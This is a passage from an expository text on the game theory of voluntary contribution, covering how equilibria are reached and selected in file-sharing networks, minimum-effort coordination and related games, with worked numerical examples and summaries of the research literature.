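An equilibrium inside the range may still be unreachable. In one of Neary's examples, six people in a network each prefer an option only if more than 60% of their neighbours choose it. The game has four equilibria, and for one particular starting point all four lie within the range. Different orders of moves lead from that point to three of them, but no order leads to the fourth.

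### Why mixed equilibria do not last

*Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* (Echenique and Edlin, 2004) shows that if complements are strict, learning moves away from any equilibrium in which at least two players randomise. The result requires that players respond short-sightedly to their beliefs, and that they do not lower their expectations after seeing others give at least as much as they had thought possible. Best-response dynamics, fictitious play and common forms of Bayesian learning satisfy the second assumption.

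For example, in the mixed equilibrium of the all-or-nothing game with ten players and a cost of 4, each player contributes with probability 1/3. If everyone's estimate of that probability is slightly too high, at 0.34, everyone strictly prefers to contribute, so all ten do. They then see far more contribution than they expected and raise their estimates further. Later play therefore doesn't correct the original error. If the estimates are slightly too low, contributions drop to zero.

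Such errors would arise even if players started exactly at the mixed equilibrium. In any one round, a player has about a 35% chance of seeing more than three others contribute and about a 38% chance of seeing fewer. In either case, a player who expects the next round to resemble the last will no longer be indifferent between contributing and not contributing.

Players in a mixed equilibrium need not randomise, because small private differences in their payoffs can lead each of them to make a definite choice that looks random to the others. Echenique and Edlin find that this common defence of mixed equilibria fails if the private differences are small enough relative to the error in beliefs.

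The mixed equilibrium is therefore a boundary between basins, like the low equilibrium. It replaces the low equilibrium as the boundary in the differential-service game with α = 2 and B = 4.5, where the low equilibrium no longer exists. Sharers in the mixed equilibrium give 0.44 each on average. If four sharers all start at 0.43, they give nothing in the next round. If they all start at 0.45, they give 1.01 in the next round, then 1.72 and 2.20, approaching the high equilibrium at 2.62.

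## Groups whose members differ

Real file sharers differ in their tastes and in whose files they want, so no single value of B describes all of them. Buragohain and colleagues used simulations to test whether the exact formula for the high equilibrium still predicts what such a group contributes on average.

### Random tastes and random links

The simulations used networks of 500 to 1,000 users with α = 1. Each user was interested in the files of only 2% of the others, picked at random, so a user in the largest network had about 20 partners. The value of each partner's files was also random. A user's total benefit, B_i, is what full access to the others' files would be worth to that user if everyone contributed one unit. Contributions started at random levels, and in each round all users switched to their best responses at the same time. A run ended when the average contribution changed by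 no more than one part in a million.

With 1,000 users and an average benefit of 6, contributions settled into a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 3.68, close to the 3.73 that the formula gives for identical users with B = 6. Results for 500 and 1,000 users were almost the same. Giving each user fewer partners slowed convergence but did not change the equilibrium.

Groups with an average benefit below 4 ended at zero contributions, as the formula predicts. Like groups of identical users, groups with a higher average benefit ended at zero if they started from very small contributions, and converged slowly if their average benefit was near 4.

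The match at 6 is close in large part because each user has 20 random partners. High-value and low-value partners largely cancel out, so users' total benefits vary much less than the values of single partners. The gap widens when benefits differ more. Suppose a large group consists of two halves with different benefits, and everyone's files are equally useful to others. If the average contribution is m, member i's best response is √(B_i × m) − 1, or zero if that is negative. The average benefit is 6 in every row of this table.

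| Benefits of the two halves | Contributions at the high equilibrium | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 3.73 and 3.73 | 3.73 |
| 3 and 9 | 2.14 and 4.45 | 3.29 |
| 1 and 11 | 0.48 and 3.92 | 2.20 |
| 0 and 12 | 0 and 3.73 | 1.87 |

The average falls because the best response grows with the square root of the benefit, so members with high benefits raise the average by less than members with low benefits lower it. Replacing B with the square of the average of √B_i makes the formula exact again, as long as everyone contributes. If half the group has a benefit of 1.5 and the other half 7.5, the average benefit is 4.5. Identical members with that benefit could sustain 2 units each, but this mixed group has no positive equilibrium.

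In the second row of the table, members with a benefit of 3 could not sustain sharing in a group of their own. In the mixed group they contribute 2.14 and earn 4.6 each, because the other half gives so much. The mixed group also has a low equilibrium where members with a benefit of 9 give half a unit and the others give nothing, so contributors and free riders can coexist when members differ. The average contribution at this equilibrium is 0.25, and contributions collapse if the group starts with a lower average.

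The average benefit across a whole network can also be low even though a group within it sustains itself. Suppose five sharers with B = 6 are in a network with 95 other people who don't want anyone's files and have no files that the five want. The average benefit is only 0.3, but the five would still give 3.73 each.

### Departures and members who never adjust

If members leave at random and a share f of them remains, each remaining member keeps a share f of its partners, and the benefit falls from B to fB. A positive equilibrium exists only if fB is at least 4, so the network can survive losing up to a share 1 − 4/B of its members. This limit is two-thirds for B = 12, as the simulations showed, and one-third for B = 6.

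Before that point, contributions fall much faster than membership. With B = 12, identical members give 9.90 each in the full network, 3.73 after half have left and 1 after two-thirds have left. A few more departures end sharing, and it doesn't restart even if everybody comes back.

The calculation assumes that departures are random. Feldman and Chuang's 2005 survey, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cites a measurement of Gnutella in which the top 1% of users supplied about 37% of the shared files. A network like that would lose far more if those users left than if a random 1% did.

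In a network with an average benefit of 6, Buragohain and colleagues also included users who always contribute a fixed amount. These users pulled the average contribution towards their own. Buragohain and colleagues count this among the disturbances that don't change the equilibrium's qualitative properties, but enough such users can change which equilibria exist.

Suppose first that the fixed amount is zero. For everyone else, these members might as well have left, so sharing collapses once they make up more than a third of the group. Now suppose that a share φ of a large group always gives one unit. The rest, who give d, respond to an average of φ + (1−φ)d, and their equilibrium condition is

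(1+d)² = 6φ + 6(1−φ)d.

If φ is above 1/6, zero is no longer an equilibrium, because the steady givers alone contribute enough to make a first contribution worthwhile. With φ = 1/5, the other members start at zero, give 0.10 in the first round, and eventually reach 2.87. So steady givers can get a new network started, but they also lower the high equilibrium, which would be 3.73 without them.

### When position in a network matters

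In the simulations, links were random and everyone had about as many as everyone else. Corbo and colleagues study what happens when some players have more links than others, using the linear-quadratic game. A player now benefits only from its neighbours in a network, and with a = 1 its best response is

x_i = 1 + k × (total contributed by its neighbours).

In a line of three people with k = 0.5, Ann and Carl are each linked to Bob but not to each other. In equilibrium, Ann and Carl each give x and Bob gives y, where x = 1 + 0.5y and y = 1 + 0.5 × 2x. Ann and Carl therefore each give 3 units and Bob gives 4. Each person's payoff is again half the square of their contribution, so Ann and Carl earn 4.5 each and Bob earns 8.

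These contributions equal a measure of network position called Bonacich centrality. A player's centrality is the total weight of all routes that start at that player and follow links, including routes that double back. A route with n links has weight k^n. Bob has one route of length zero, two of length one, two of length two and four of length three, so his total begins 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 and converges to 4. Each route represents a chain of influence, such as Ann's contribution encouraging Bob's, which encourages Carl's.

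The symmetric formula underestimates this group's average contribution. The three people have 4/3 neighbours on average, and identical players with that many neighbours would each give 1/(1 − 0.5 × 4/3) = 3 units, but the actual average is 3.33. Differences in the number of links never lower the average in this game, because the players with the most links give more, and their contributions lead the most neighbours to give more too. In the two-halves example, differences in taste lowered the average.

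Corbo and colleagues also ask how a designer should arrange a fixed number of links. They find that when k is high, networks built around a hub do best, and that nearly the same networks maximise total contributions and total welfare. With five people, four links and k = 0.4, the two extremes are:

| Arrangement | Contributions | Total contributed | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.38, 3.46, 3.77, 3.46, 2.38 | 15.5 | 24.8 |
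| Hub with four neighbours | 7.22 from the hub, 3.89 from each of the others | 22.8 | 56.3 |

The hub arrangement depends heavily on one person, because if the hub leaves, the other four have no neighbours and each drops to 1 unit. It also guarantees a unique equilibrium over a smaller range of k than the line does. A unique equilibrium exists when k times the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix is below 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly influence builds up as it travels around the network. It is 2 for the hub and about 1.73 for the line, so k must stay below 0.5 for the hub and about 0.58 for the line.

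Corbo and colleagues describe equilibria above the limit in which some players contribute nothing, but these can't occur under their payoff rule, because the best response is always at least 1. In a connected network without a cap on contributions, no equilibrium exists above the limit, as in the symmetric game.

### False reports

A rule that ties access to contribution works only if the other members know what each member actually contributes. The differential-service game assumes they do. A later scheme, in *Incentive and Service Differentiation in P2P Networks* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2006), makes the same assumption. It divides an uploader's bandwidth partly according to recorded contributions, and the paper leaves the secure reporting of those records to other work.

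If members can claim any contribution they like, they have no incentive to share. When the four file sharers give 2 units each, an honest member earns 4. A member who gives nothing but claims a very large contribution gets nearly full access to the others' files, worth 9. Since access no longer depends on real contributions, giving only lowers a member's payoff, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

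If members can exaggerate their contributions only to a limited extent, the damage is also limited. When everyone can overstate their contribution tenfold, the claimed amounts satisfy the same equilibrium condition that the real amounts did before. At the high equilibrium, the four sharers still claim 2 units each, but each gives 0.2 and earns 0.4. A designer who noticed this could restore real contributions to 2 units each by making the reference amount D₀ ten times larger.

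Buragohain and colleagues recognise the incentive to misreport and suggest that each user's neighbours in the network monitor its disk space and uptime, though they concede that users could still collude. If a liar who is caught gets nothing, lying brings no gain among the four sharers when the chance of escaping detection is at most 4/9, since an honest member gets 4 and an undetected liar gets 9. In general, the chance of escaping must be at most p(d)², the square of an honest member's access. This limit is higher in larger groups, so they can use weaker audits. For B = 6, it is 62%.

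Auditing real transfers doesn't solve the problem if the transfers are pointless. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, examined a month of complete logs from Maze, a Chinese network whose central server recorded every transfer. More than 161,000 people used it that month. Users earned 1.5 points per megabyte uploaded and lost at most 1 point per megabyte downloaded. If two users sent each other 10 gigabytes, each of them gained at least 5,000 points. One user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times. In 73 pairs, the partners uploaded more to each other than to everyone else combined.

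Lian and colleagues could observe patterns but not users' intentions, and one of their tests flagged the network's biggest uploader, who was probably innocent. Still, judging from the logs, some users seem to have treated raising their score as a goal in itself.

One defence is to give less weight to praise from strangers. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated users who could either serve a request or ignore it. Serving lowered the user's own payoff by 1 and raised the other person's by 7. When free riders vouched for one another in a shared record, cooperation failed at every group size. Cooperation recovered when each user counted only service they could trace back to themselves through a chain of past transfers. Free riders who had served nobody outside their circle then had no standing, even if they vouched for one another.

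### New identities

Members can also escape a bad record by leaving and rejoining under another name. In the pure differential-service game this gains them nothing, because a newcomer who gives nothing has no access. The same rule prevents newcomers from trying the network before they contribute, so Buragohain and colleagues suggest crediting new users with a default contribution for a limited time.

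If the default is too generous, members can exploit it by rejoining repeatedly. A newcomer among the four sharers who gets credit for 1 unit can reach half of the others' files, worth 4.5, so someone who keeps rejoining and never contributes would earn more than honest members, who earn 4. If members lose nothing by rejoining, the credit must be at most 0.8 units, which gives access to 4/9 of the files, the same p(d)² limit as for audits. If they lose something by rejoining, the credit can be higher. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes this kind of rule for reputations, with newcomers starting at the highest level that still makes rejoining unprofitable.

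Free identities do similar harm in models where users choose whether to help one another. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), Feldman and Chuang prove that free riders who change names after every meeting always do better than players who help at first and then copy what their partner last did. A high enough price for a new identity removes this advantage.

If members instead rely on shared reputations, and half of them start with a good one, they can drive out the name-changers only by helping strangers less than half the time. This lowers welfare even after the name-changers have gone. Honest members still meet people whose record they don't know, so average welfare is proportional to the probability of helping a stranger.

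Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, find that penalising all newcomers hurts performance significantly only when high turnover brings in many real newcomers. In the simulations by Feldman and colleagues with shared records, always helping strangers failed completely against name-changers. Refusing all strangers worked, and so did helping them about as often as recent strangers had helped others, until around a tenth of the population was replaced each round. With only private records, refusing strangers also failed, because honest users never got the first favour they needed to start cooperating.

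File-sharing communities still face both problems. Private BitTorrent trackers admit only members who upload enough relative to their downloads, but they rely on figures that users report themselves and can inflate, according to *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the receiver sign a receipt for every piece of a file, which adds less than 5% to transfer times in a prototype at typical piece sizes. A sender could then no longer invent uploads alone, but the receiver who signs might be the same person under another identity, or might not want the file.

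## Repeated play with occasional mistakes

If players always choose exact best responses, a network in which nobody shares stays that way. But people sometimes misjudge, experiment or forget. If every player has some small chance of doing so in any round, a group can get from any equilibrium to any other, and the share of time it spends at each one in the long run doesn't depend on where it started.

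An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends there stays positive as the rate of mistakes goes to zero. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* credits Dean Foster and Peyton Young with introducing the concept in 1990. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) then made it a standard way to choose between equilibria.

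### Counting mistakes

In the all-or-nothing game with ten players, each of m contributors gets m − c. In each round everyone chooses a best response to the previous round, except that each player independently has a small chance ε of doing the opposite. Indifferent players repeat their last choice.

When contributing costs 4, best responses lead to full contribution if at least four players are contributing. If three or fewer are, best responses lead back to zero under this rule for ties. Moving from zero to full contribution therefore takes four simultaneous mistakes. Play returns to zero only if seven of the ten players drop out at once, leaving three.

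When ε is small, the probability of four simultaneous mistakes is roughly 210ε⁴, since there are 210 ways to choose four players from ten, and the probability of seven is roughly 120ε⁷. A group at zero is therefore far more likely to leave that state than a group at full contribution is, and as ε shrinks, the share of time play spends at full contribution approaches one.

At a cost of 7 the numbers are reversed, with seven mistakes needed to start full contribution and four to end it. Only zero contribution is then stochastically stable, although everyone would earn 3 more at full contribution. For any whole-number cost c from 1 to 10, starting full contribution takes c mistakes and ending it takes 11 − c. Full contribution is therefore stochastically stable at costs below 5.5 and zero contribution at costs above it, even though the group gains from full contribution at any cost below 10.

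The dividing line is also where q, the probability of contributing in the mixed equilibrium, equals one half. The mixed equilibrium separates the two basins of attraction, so when q is below one half, full contribution has the larger basin and takes more mistakes to leave. At a cost of 4, for example, q is 1/3.

In games with two players and two choices, this is the test for risk dominance, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) gives an example in which two players get 8 each if both choose 1 and 6 each if both choose 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. If the other player is equally likely to make either choice, choosing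 1 earns 4 on average and choosing 2 earns 5, so 2 is risk-dominant. When a population plays this game with occasional mistakes, its players almost always end up choosing 2 and getting 6 each.

Young's players know less than this, since each sees only part of what others did in the past and chooses the best reply to that. When mistakes are rare, one convention typically still prevails almost all the time. Young also proves a theorem for finding that convention when there are more than two candidates. For each equilibrium, one finds the set of routes leading to it from all the others that requires the fewest mistakes in total. The equilibrium with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

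### Potentials and log-linear learning

Counting treats all mistakes as equally likely, whatever they cost. Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume studied in the early 1990s, makes costly mistakes rarer. In each round one randomly chosen player revises, and chooses each option with a probability proportional to

exp(payoff/μ),

where the payoff is what the option would earn against the others' current choices and μ measures the noise. At μ = 1 and a cost of 4, a player in a group of non-contributors would lose 3 by contributing and does so 4.7% of the time. A player in a group of contributors would lose 6 by dropping out and does so 0.25% of the time.

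The long-run result is easy to calculate if the game has an exact potential, which is a single function V of all the players' choices. When only one player changes their choice, V changes by exactly the change in that player's payoff. Goeree and Holt trace the use of potentials to Robert Rosenthal in 1973 and the general theory to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley in 1996.

Suppose two states x and y differ only in one player's choice. When that player revises, the chance of choosing y is exp((V(y) − V(x))/μ) times the chance of choosing x. If the group spends time in each state in proportion to exp(V/μ), moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x. The same holds for every such pair, so these proportions stay constant and are the long-run shares of time spent in each state. As μ goes to zero, the group spends almost all its time in the states where V is highest.

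In the all-or-nothing game with ten players, the m-th player to join gains m − c. Adding these gains gives

V = m(m+1)/2 − cm.

The potential is 0 when nobody contributes and 55 − 10c when everybody does. Log-linear learning therefore selects full contribution when the cost is below 5.5, the same threshold as before. Total welfare at full contribution is 100 − 10c, which is 45 higher than the potential because it includes what each new contributor adds to the benefits of those who joined earlier. Players ignore that gain when deciding whether to join, so the potential excludes it.

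In some contribution games, the potential is highest where total welfare is highest. *Contribution Games in Networks* (Anshelevich and Hoefer, 2010) studies people who divide a fixed budget of effort among their relationships, with both partners getting the same reward from each relationship. If one person gains by shifting effort, their partners together gain the same amount, so half of total welfare is an exact potential. Log-linear learning therefore favours the best outcome for the group. Without mistakes, players may stop at an equilibrium where total welfare is lower by an arbitrarily large factor.

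### The minimum-effort game

The minimum-effort game has the exact potential

V = min(e_1, …, e_N) − c × (e_1 + … + e_N).

The first term is the output one player receives, and the second is what all N players pay. When a single player changes its effort, only its own cost and the minimum change, so V changes by that player's gain. V is highest when all efforts are equal, because any effort above the minimum only adds cost. At a common effort e,

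V = e − cNe = (1 − cN)e.

The highest effort maximises the potential if cN is below 1, and the lowest effort does if cN is above 1. When c is 0.4, two players should therefore end up at the highest effort, but three should end up at the lowest. For ten players to end up at the highest effort, c must be below 0.1, even though they would all prefer that outcome whenever c is below 1.

Group size matters because extra effort benefits a player only if everyone else works at least as hard, which is less likely in a larger group. If all mistakes are equally likely, repeated play with three or more players leads to the lowest effort, even if c is 0.01. One player's mistake is enough to make everyone else lower their effort, but raising the minimum takes simultaneous mistakes by at least N − 1 players.

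Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, study noise that does not vanish. In their logit equilibrium, each player chooses efforts with probabilities proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ), and each player's expectations match what the others actually do. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria but only one logit equilibrium. The logit equilibrium maximises the expected value of V plus μ times a measure of how spread out the players' choices are. They call this sum the stochastic potential.

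For two players, the condition on the common distribution of efforts is

μf′(e) = f(e) × (1 − F(e) − c),

where F(e) is the probability that a player's effort is below e, f is its density and f′ is the slope of f. The bracket is the expected gain from a little more effort. It raises the minimum only if the other player is working harder, which has probability 1 − F(e), and it always costs c. The density is highest where the bracket is zero. With c at 0.25, the most common effort has three-quarters of all choices below it, and with c at 0.75 only a quarter. A higher cost therefore pushes effort down, unlike in the mixed Nash equilibria.

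Players can reach the logit equilibrium without calculating it. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), the same three economists model a process in which each player moves in the direction that raises its expected payoff, subject to random shocks. They find that this process is stable in every game with an exact potential. Since the minimum-effort game has only one logit equilibrium, the process leads to it from any starting point.

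A designer who controls how the players adjust, as with machines that share a task, does not have to rely on mistakes. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, study games with a collective benefit and individual costs. They add a small term to the potential so that it has a single peak, close to an equilibrium of the original game. Best responses may stop short of that peak if payoffs have kinks, as they do in the minimum-effort game. Their algorithm repeatedly maximises a simpler function that lies below the potential and touches it at the current point, and it converges to the peak exponentially fast. But the algorithm climbs the potential, and in the minimum-effort game with cN above 1, the potential peaks at the equilibrium that is worst for every player.

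### A potential for the differential-service game

The differential-service game has no exact potential. If it had one, a small increase in Bob's contribution would change Ann's marginal payoff by as much as the same increase in Ann's contribution changes Bob's. With α = 1, those effects are b/(1+d_A)² and b/(1+d_B)², which differ whenever Ann and Bob contribute different amounts.

The game does have a function that leads to the same best responses. Player i's marginal payoff is bS/(1+d_i)² − 1. Multiplying it by (1+d_i)², which is always positive, leaves its sign unchanged and gives

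bS − (1+d_i)².

This is the rate at which the following function changes with d_i:

P = b × (sum over all pairs of d_i × d_j) − (sum over all players of ((1+d_i)³ − 1)/3).

With the others' contributions fixed, P and the player's payoff therefore rise and fall together, so they peak at the same contribution. This makes P a best-response potential, which increases whenever one player switches from a worse contribution to the best one, but not by the amount that the player gains. Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006), in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, prove that similar functions exist for a broad class of games, including games with strategic complements where players respond to an aggregate such as the total of the others' contributions.

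If everyone gives d, P per player is

Bd²/2 − ((1+d)³ − 1)/3.

At zero this is 0. At a positive equilibrium B equals (1+d)²/d, and substituting that gives

d(d² − 3)/6.

The high equilibrium therefore beats zero if d is above √3, which means that

B > (1+√3)²/√3 = 2 + 4/√3, or about 4.31.

No other state can do better, because a maximum of P must be an equilibrium and the low equilibrium always has a negative value.

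For the four file sharers, B is 4.5, and P per player is 1/3 at the high equilibrium, 0 when nobody contributes and −0.23 at the low equilibrium. If a unit of another player's files were worth 1.4 instead of 1.5, B would be 4.2. The high equilibrium would still exist, with each player contributing 1.56 units and receiving a payoff of 2.43, but P per player there would be −0.15, so P would be highest when nobody contributes.

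Above 4.31, this result is close to what Buragohain and colleagues claimed, but it applies to a process with mistakes, which they did not analyse. It also requires a particular kind of noise. If players choose contributions with probabilities proportional to exp(P/μ), the argument from log-linear learning applies with P in place of V. But a small change in contribution that lowers a player's payoff lowers P by (1+d)² times as much, so this noise makes players nine times as sensitive to payoff losses when they contribute two units as when they contribute nothing.

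If all mistakes are equally likely, repeated play can favour a different equilibrium. Suppose four sharers with B = 4.1 all respond simultaneously. If nobody is sharing and one of them gives 4 units by mistake, the other three respond by giving 1.34 each, and the group rises to the high equilibrium. If one sharer at the high equilibrium drops to zero by mistake, the group recovers, but sharing ends if two do. Because it takes fewer mistakes to start sharing than to end it, the high equilibrium is stochastically stable, even though P is highest at zero for this value of B. The cut-off of 4.31 therefore depends on the model of mistakes as well as on the game.

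### How long the long run is

Stochastic stability describes an average over a very long time. The table shows about how long the ten players take to move between equilibria in the all-or-nothing game with a cost of 4, if mistakes are equally likely.

| Chance of a mistake per player per round | Rounds until contributing starts | Rounds until it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 110,000 |
| 5% | 970 | 12 million |
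| 1% | 500,000 | 860 billion |

Stochastic stability gives a sharper prediction when mistakes are rarer, but the group then takes longer to reach the predicted equilibrium. At a 1% mistake rate and one round a day, ten people who start by contributing zero would take about 1,400 years on average to reach it. Over any realistic period, their starting point predicts their behaviour better than stochastic stability does.

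The wait is even longer in larger groups. In a group of 100 where q is again 1/3, 34 people must err at once, which takes more than 10⁴¹ rounds at an error rate of 1%.

Glenn Ellison made this objection in 1993 and showed that the wait can be short if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the hundred sit in a circle, and each gains by contributing if at least one of their two neighbours contributes. If two adjacent people contribute by mistake in the same round, each then has a reason to continue. Their outer neighbours join in the next round, and contributing spreads around the circle in 49 rounds. With a mistake rate of 1%, such a pair appears about once in a hundred rounds.

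### Mistake rates that vary

Bergin and Lipman question the assumption that mistakes are equally common everywhere. If mistakes are experiments, people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to make them. In their example, a population earning 8 each might experiment much less than one earning 6 each. They set the mistake rate at ε in the basin of the worse equilibrium and ε^a in the basin of the better one. In a large population, the prediction switches to the better equilibrium once a exceeds 3/2.

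The same change can make repeated play favour full contribution in the all-or-nothing game with a cost of 7. Leaving zero contribution takes seven mistakes, which have a probability of order ε⁷. Leaving full contribution takes four, which have a probability of order ε^(4a). If a is above 7/4, the second probability shrinks faster as ε falls. For example, if players err 1% of the time when few contribute and 0.01% of the time when at least seven do, the group spends more than fifty rounds at full contribution for every round at zero.

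Bergin and Lipman prove that, for any long-run outcome possible without mistakes, some set of arbitrarily small mistake rates makes the group's behaviour approach it. Any equilibrium at which each player would lose by deviating alone can therefore be the prediction. But the ratio between the mistake rates must keep growing as the rates shrink. If contented players err half as often as discontented ones, the number of mistakes needed to move between equilibria still decides the outcome.

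Bergin and Lipman argue that a prediction needs an account of why people err, since different accounts imply different error rates. They don't conclude that all patterns of mistakes are equally plausible. People who experiment might do so less often when they earn more, while people who miscalculate might err more in complicated situations. Bergin and Lipman also cite Blume's result about people who experiment less the longer they have been in a state. The equilibria that a group visits often in its early rounds can then become very hard to leave, so history again affects which equilibrium the group plays.

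### Imitation

Players may also copy whoever is doing well instead of working out a best response. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, assume that people meet in random pairs and then adopt whichever choice earned more on average. They find that in symmetric games with two players and two choices, this imitation selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff, even if the other is risk-dominant, and reaches it relatively fast.

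Bergin and Lipman's example shows why. Suppose a hundred people all choose 2 and earn 6 each. If two of them choose 1 by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 8 each, and everyone copies them. If everyone chooses 1 instead, a person who chooses 2 by mistake earns 4 when meeting someone who chose 1. The other person earns 0, which lowers the average for choice 1, but that average falls below 4 only if more than a third of the population errs. Two mistakes can therefore move the population to the better equilibrium, while moving it away takes at least 34. The wait is shorter because two mistakes are enough however large the population is.

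The result depends on people outside successful pairs being able to see them. Within a single group, imitation can have the opposite effect. In the minimum-effort game, everyone receives the same output, so whoever works least earns most. The four file sharers have the same problem at their high equilibrium. If one cuts its contribution from 2 units to 1, its payoff falls from 4 to 3.5, but the other three sharers' payoffs fall to 3. A sharer who copies the highest earner would therefore cut back as well. If all four then give 1 unit, they earn 1.25 each, and someone who cuts to half a unit again earns more than the rest, so imitation lowers contributions further, even though best responses would bring the group back up to 2.

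*Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2007) extends the analysis of imitation with mistakes to games with any finite number of choices and gives conditions under which such imitation selects a single equilibrium.

### Slightly uncertain payoffs

The global games approach, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed around 1990, selects an equilibrium without relying on mistakes or repeated play. Each player sees the payoffs with a small private error and so cannot be sure what the others have seen.

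Suppose the ten players in the all-or-nothing game each see a slightly inaccurate estimate of the cost. Someone whose estimate is well below 1 contributes whatever the others do, and someone whose estimate is well above 10 stays out. A player whose estimate is just above 1 should also contribute, because some of the others probably have lower estimates and will contribute. That gives players with slightly higher estimates a reason to contribute, and the reasoning repeats for higher estimates still. Similar reasoning starts at 10 and works downwards, giving players with slightly lower estimates a reason to stay out.

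The two chains meet at one cost. A player whose estimate equals that cost expects players with lower estimates to contribute and those with higher estimates to stay out. If the errors are small and the player knew little about the cost beforehand, it considers its estimate equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. The number of other contributors is then equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, so the player expects 5.5 contributors on average, including itself. It should contribute if the cost is below 5.5, which is also the dividing line in repeated play with mistakes.

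In the minimum-effort game with two effort levels, the same belief gives a probability of 1/N that all the others choose high effort. The extra effort raises the expected payoff if 1/N > c, which is again the condition cN < 1.

*Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) applies this method to an economy where firms gain more from an expensive technology when other firms produce more. Firms receive private signals about productivity. If these are informative enough, the model has a unique equilibrium, in which current conditions determine what firms do. But history still matters, because successful coordination leads to investment, and a larger capital stock makes it easier to coordinate next time. The capital stock has two stable levels, and a large temporary shock can move the economy permanently from the high one to the low one. In the calibrated model, the shocks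 of 2007–2009 are large enough to do this. So when what players build up in one round affects the next, a game with a unique equilibrium can still have more than one long-run outcome.

Public information weakens the argument for uniqueness. If all ten players also see an accurate published estimate of the cost, each has a good idea of what the others believe, and there can again be several equilibria. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel acknowledge that prices can provide this kind of information in an economy. They also cite work by Gaetano Gaballo in which adding a very small amount of private uncertainty to a model with one equilibrium produces several.

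### Disagreement in larger groups

With two players and two choices, risk dominance, potentials, the standard count of mistakes and global games all select the same equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games* (Kim, 1996) shows that selection criteria can disagree when there are more players. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) studies selection when any number of players choose between a safe action and a risky one, as in the all-or-nothing game.

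The methods agree on a dividing line of 5.5 in that game because a contributor's benefit rises by the same amount with every new contributor. Under the threshold rule, where contributors get 10 if at least five of the ten players contribute and nothing otherwise, they disagree:

| Method | Selects full contribution if the cost is below |
|---|---|
| Counting mistakes, same ten players every round | 10 |
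| Counting mistakes, groups of ten drawn at random from a large population | 7.46 |
| Exact potential with log-linear learning | 6 |
| Global game | 6 |

In the first row, players know exactly how many others contributed last time and consider only whether the threshold will be met, so four mistakes start full contribution and seven end it at any cost below 10. In the second row, people respond to the share of the whole population that contributes. The test is whether contributing gives a higher expected payoff than not contributing when that share is one half, in which case the probability that at least four of nine others contribute is 0.746. In the global game, the number of other contributors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and six of these ten numbers are enough to meet the threshold, so the probability is 0.6. The potential gives the same figure, because six of the ten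 players gain 10 as they join one after another.

At a cost of 7, whether the group ends up contributing therefore depends on how its members learn and make mistakes, even with the same payoffs. The gap between the two cost thresholds can be much wider. In a minimum-effort game with ten players and two effort levels, the potential selects high effort if c is below 0.1, while counting mistakes in a large population selects it only if c is below (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002.

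Maruta and Okada (2007), in *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, use Young's model to study games with two choices and any number of players. Stochastic stability depends heavily on the payoffs when the group is almost evenly split, unless players lose far more by deviating from one equilibrium than from the other. The threshold rule behaves similarly when the same ten people play every round. Raising the threshold from five contributors to seven doesn't change the payoffs when nobody contributes or when everybody does. But it then takes seven mistakes to start contribution and four to end it, so the stochastically stable equilibrium changes from everybody contributing to nobody contributing.

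## Grouping players by what they contribute

In the games so far, a player's contribution affects what it receives from a fixed set of partners. Contributions can also determine who the partners are. For example, a university may admit the applicants with the best exam results, who then study together. Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues build a game on this idea in *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping* (2010). Each of n players has the same budget and decides how much of it to give. The organiser ranks the players by contribution, breaking ties at random. The s highest contributors form the first group, the next s the second, and so on. Each group then plays the linear public goods game among its own members. Each unit a player gives returns R to every member of the player's group, including the player, with R between 1/s and 1.

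### Zero, and a second equilibrium

With 16 players in groups of four, a budget of 1 each and R = 0.4, every player keeps 1 if nobody gives. If only one player gives its whole budget, it ranks first, but its three partners have given nothing, so it ends with 0.4. Everyone giving nothing is therefore still an equilibrium.

But giving nothing is no longer dominant. Suppose 12 others give everything and three give nothing. A player who also gives nothing joins the last group, where nobody gives, and keeps 1. If it gives everything instead, 13 tied contributors compete for 12 places in groups where everybody contributes. It gets one with probability 12/13 and earns 1.6; otherwise it earns 0.4. Its average payoff is 1.51.

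| Others who give everything | Expected payoff from giving everything | Expected payoff from giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| 14 | 1.52 | 1.80 |
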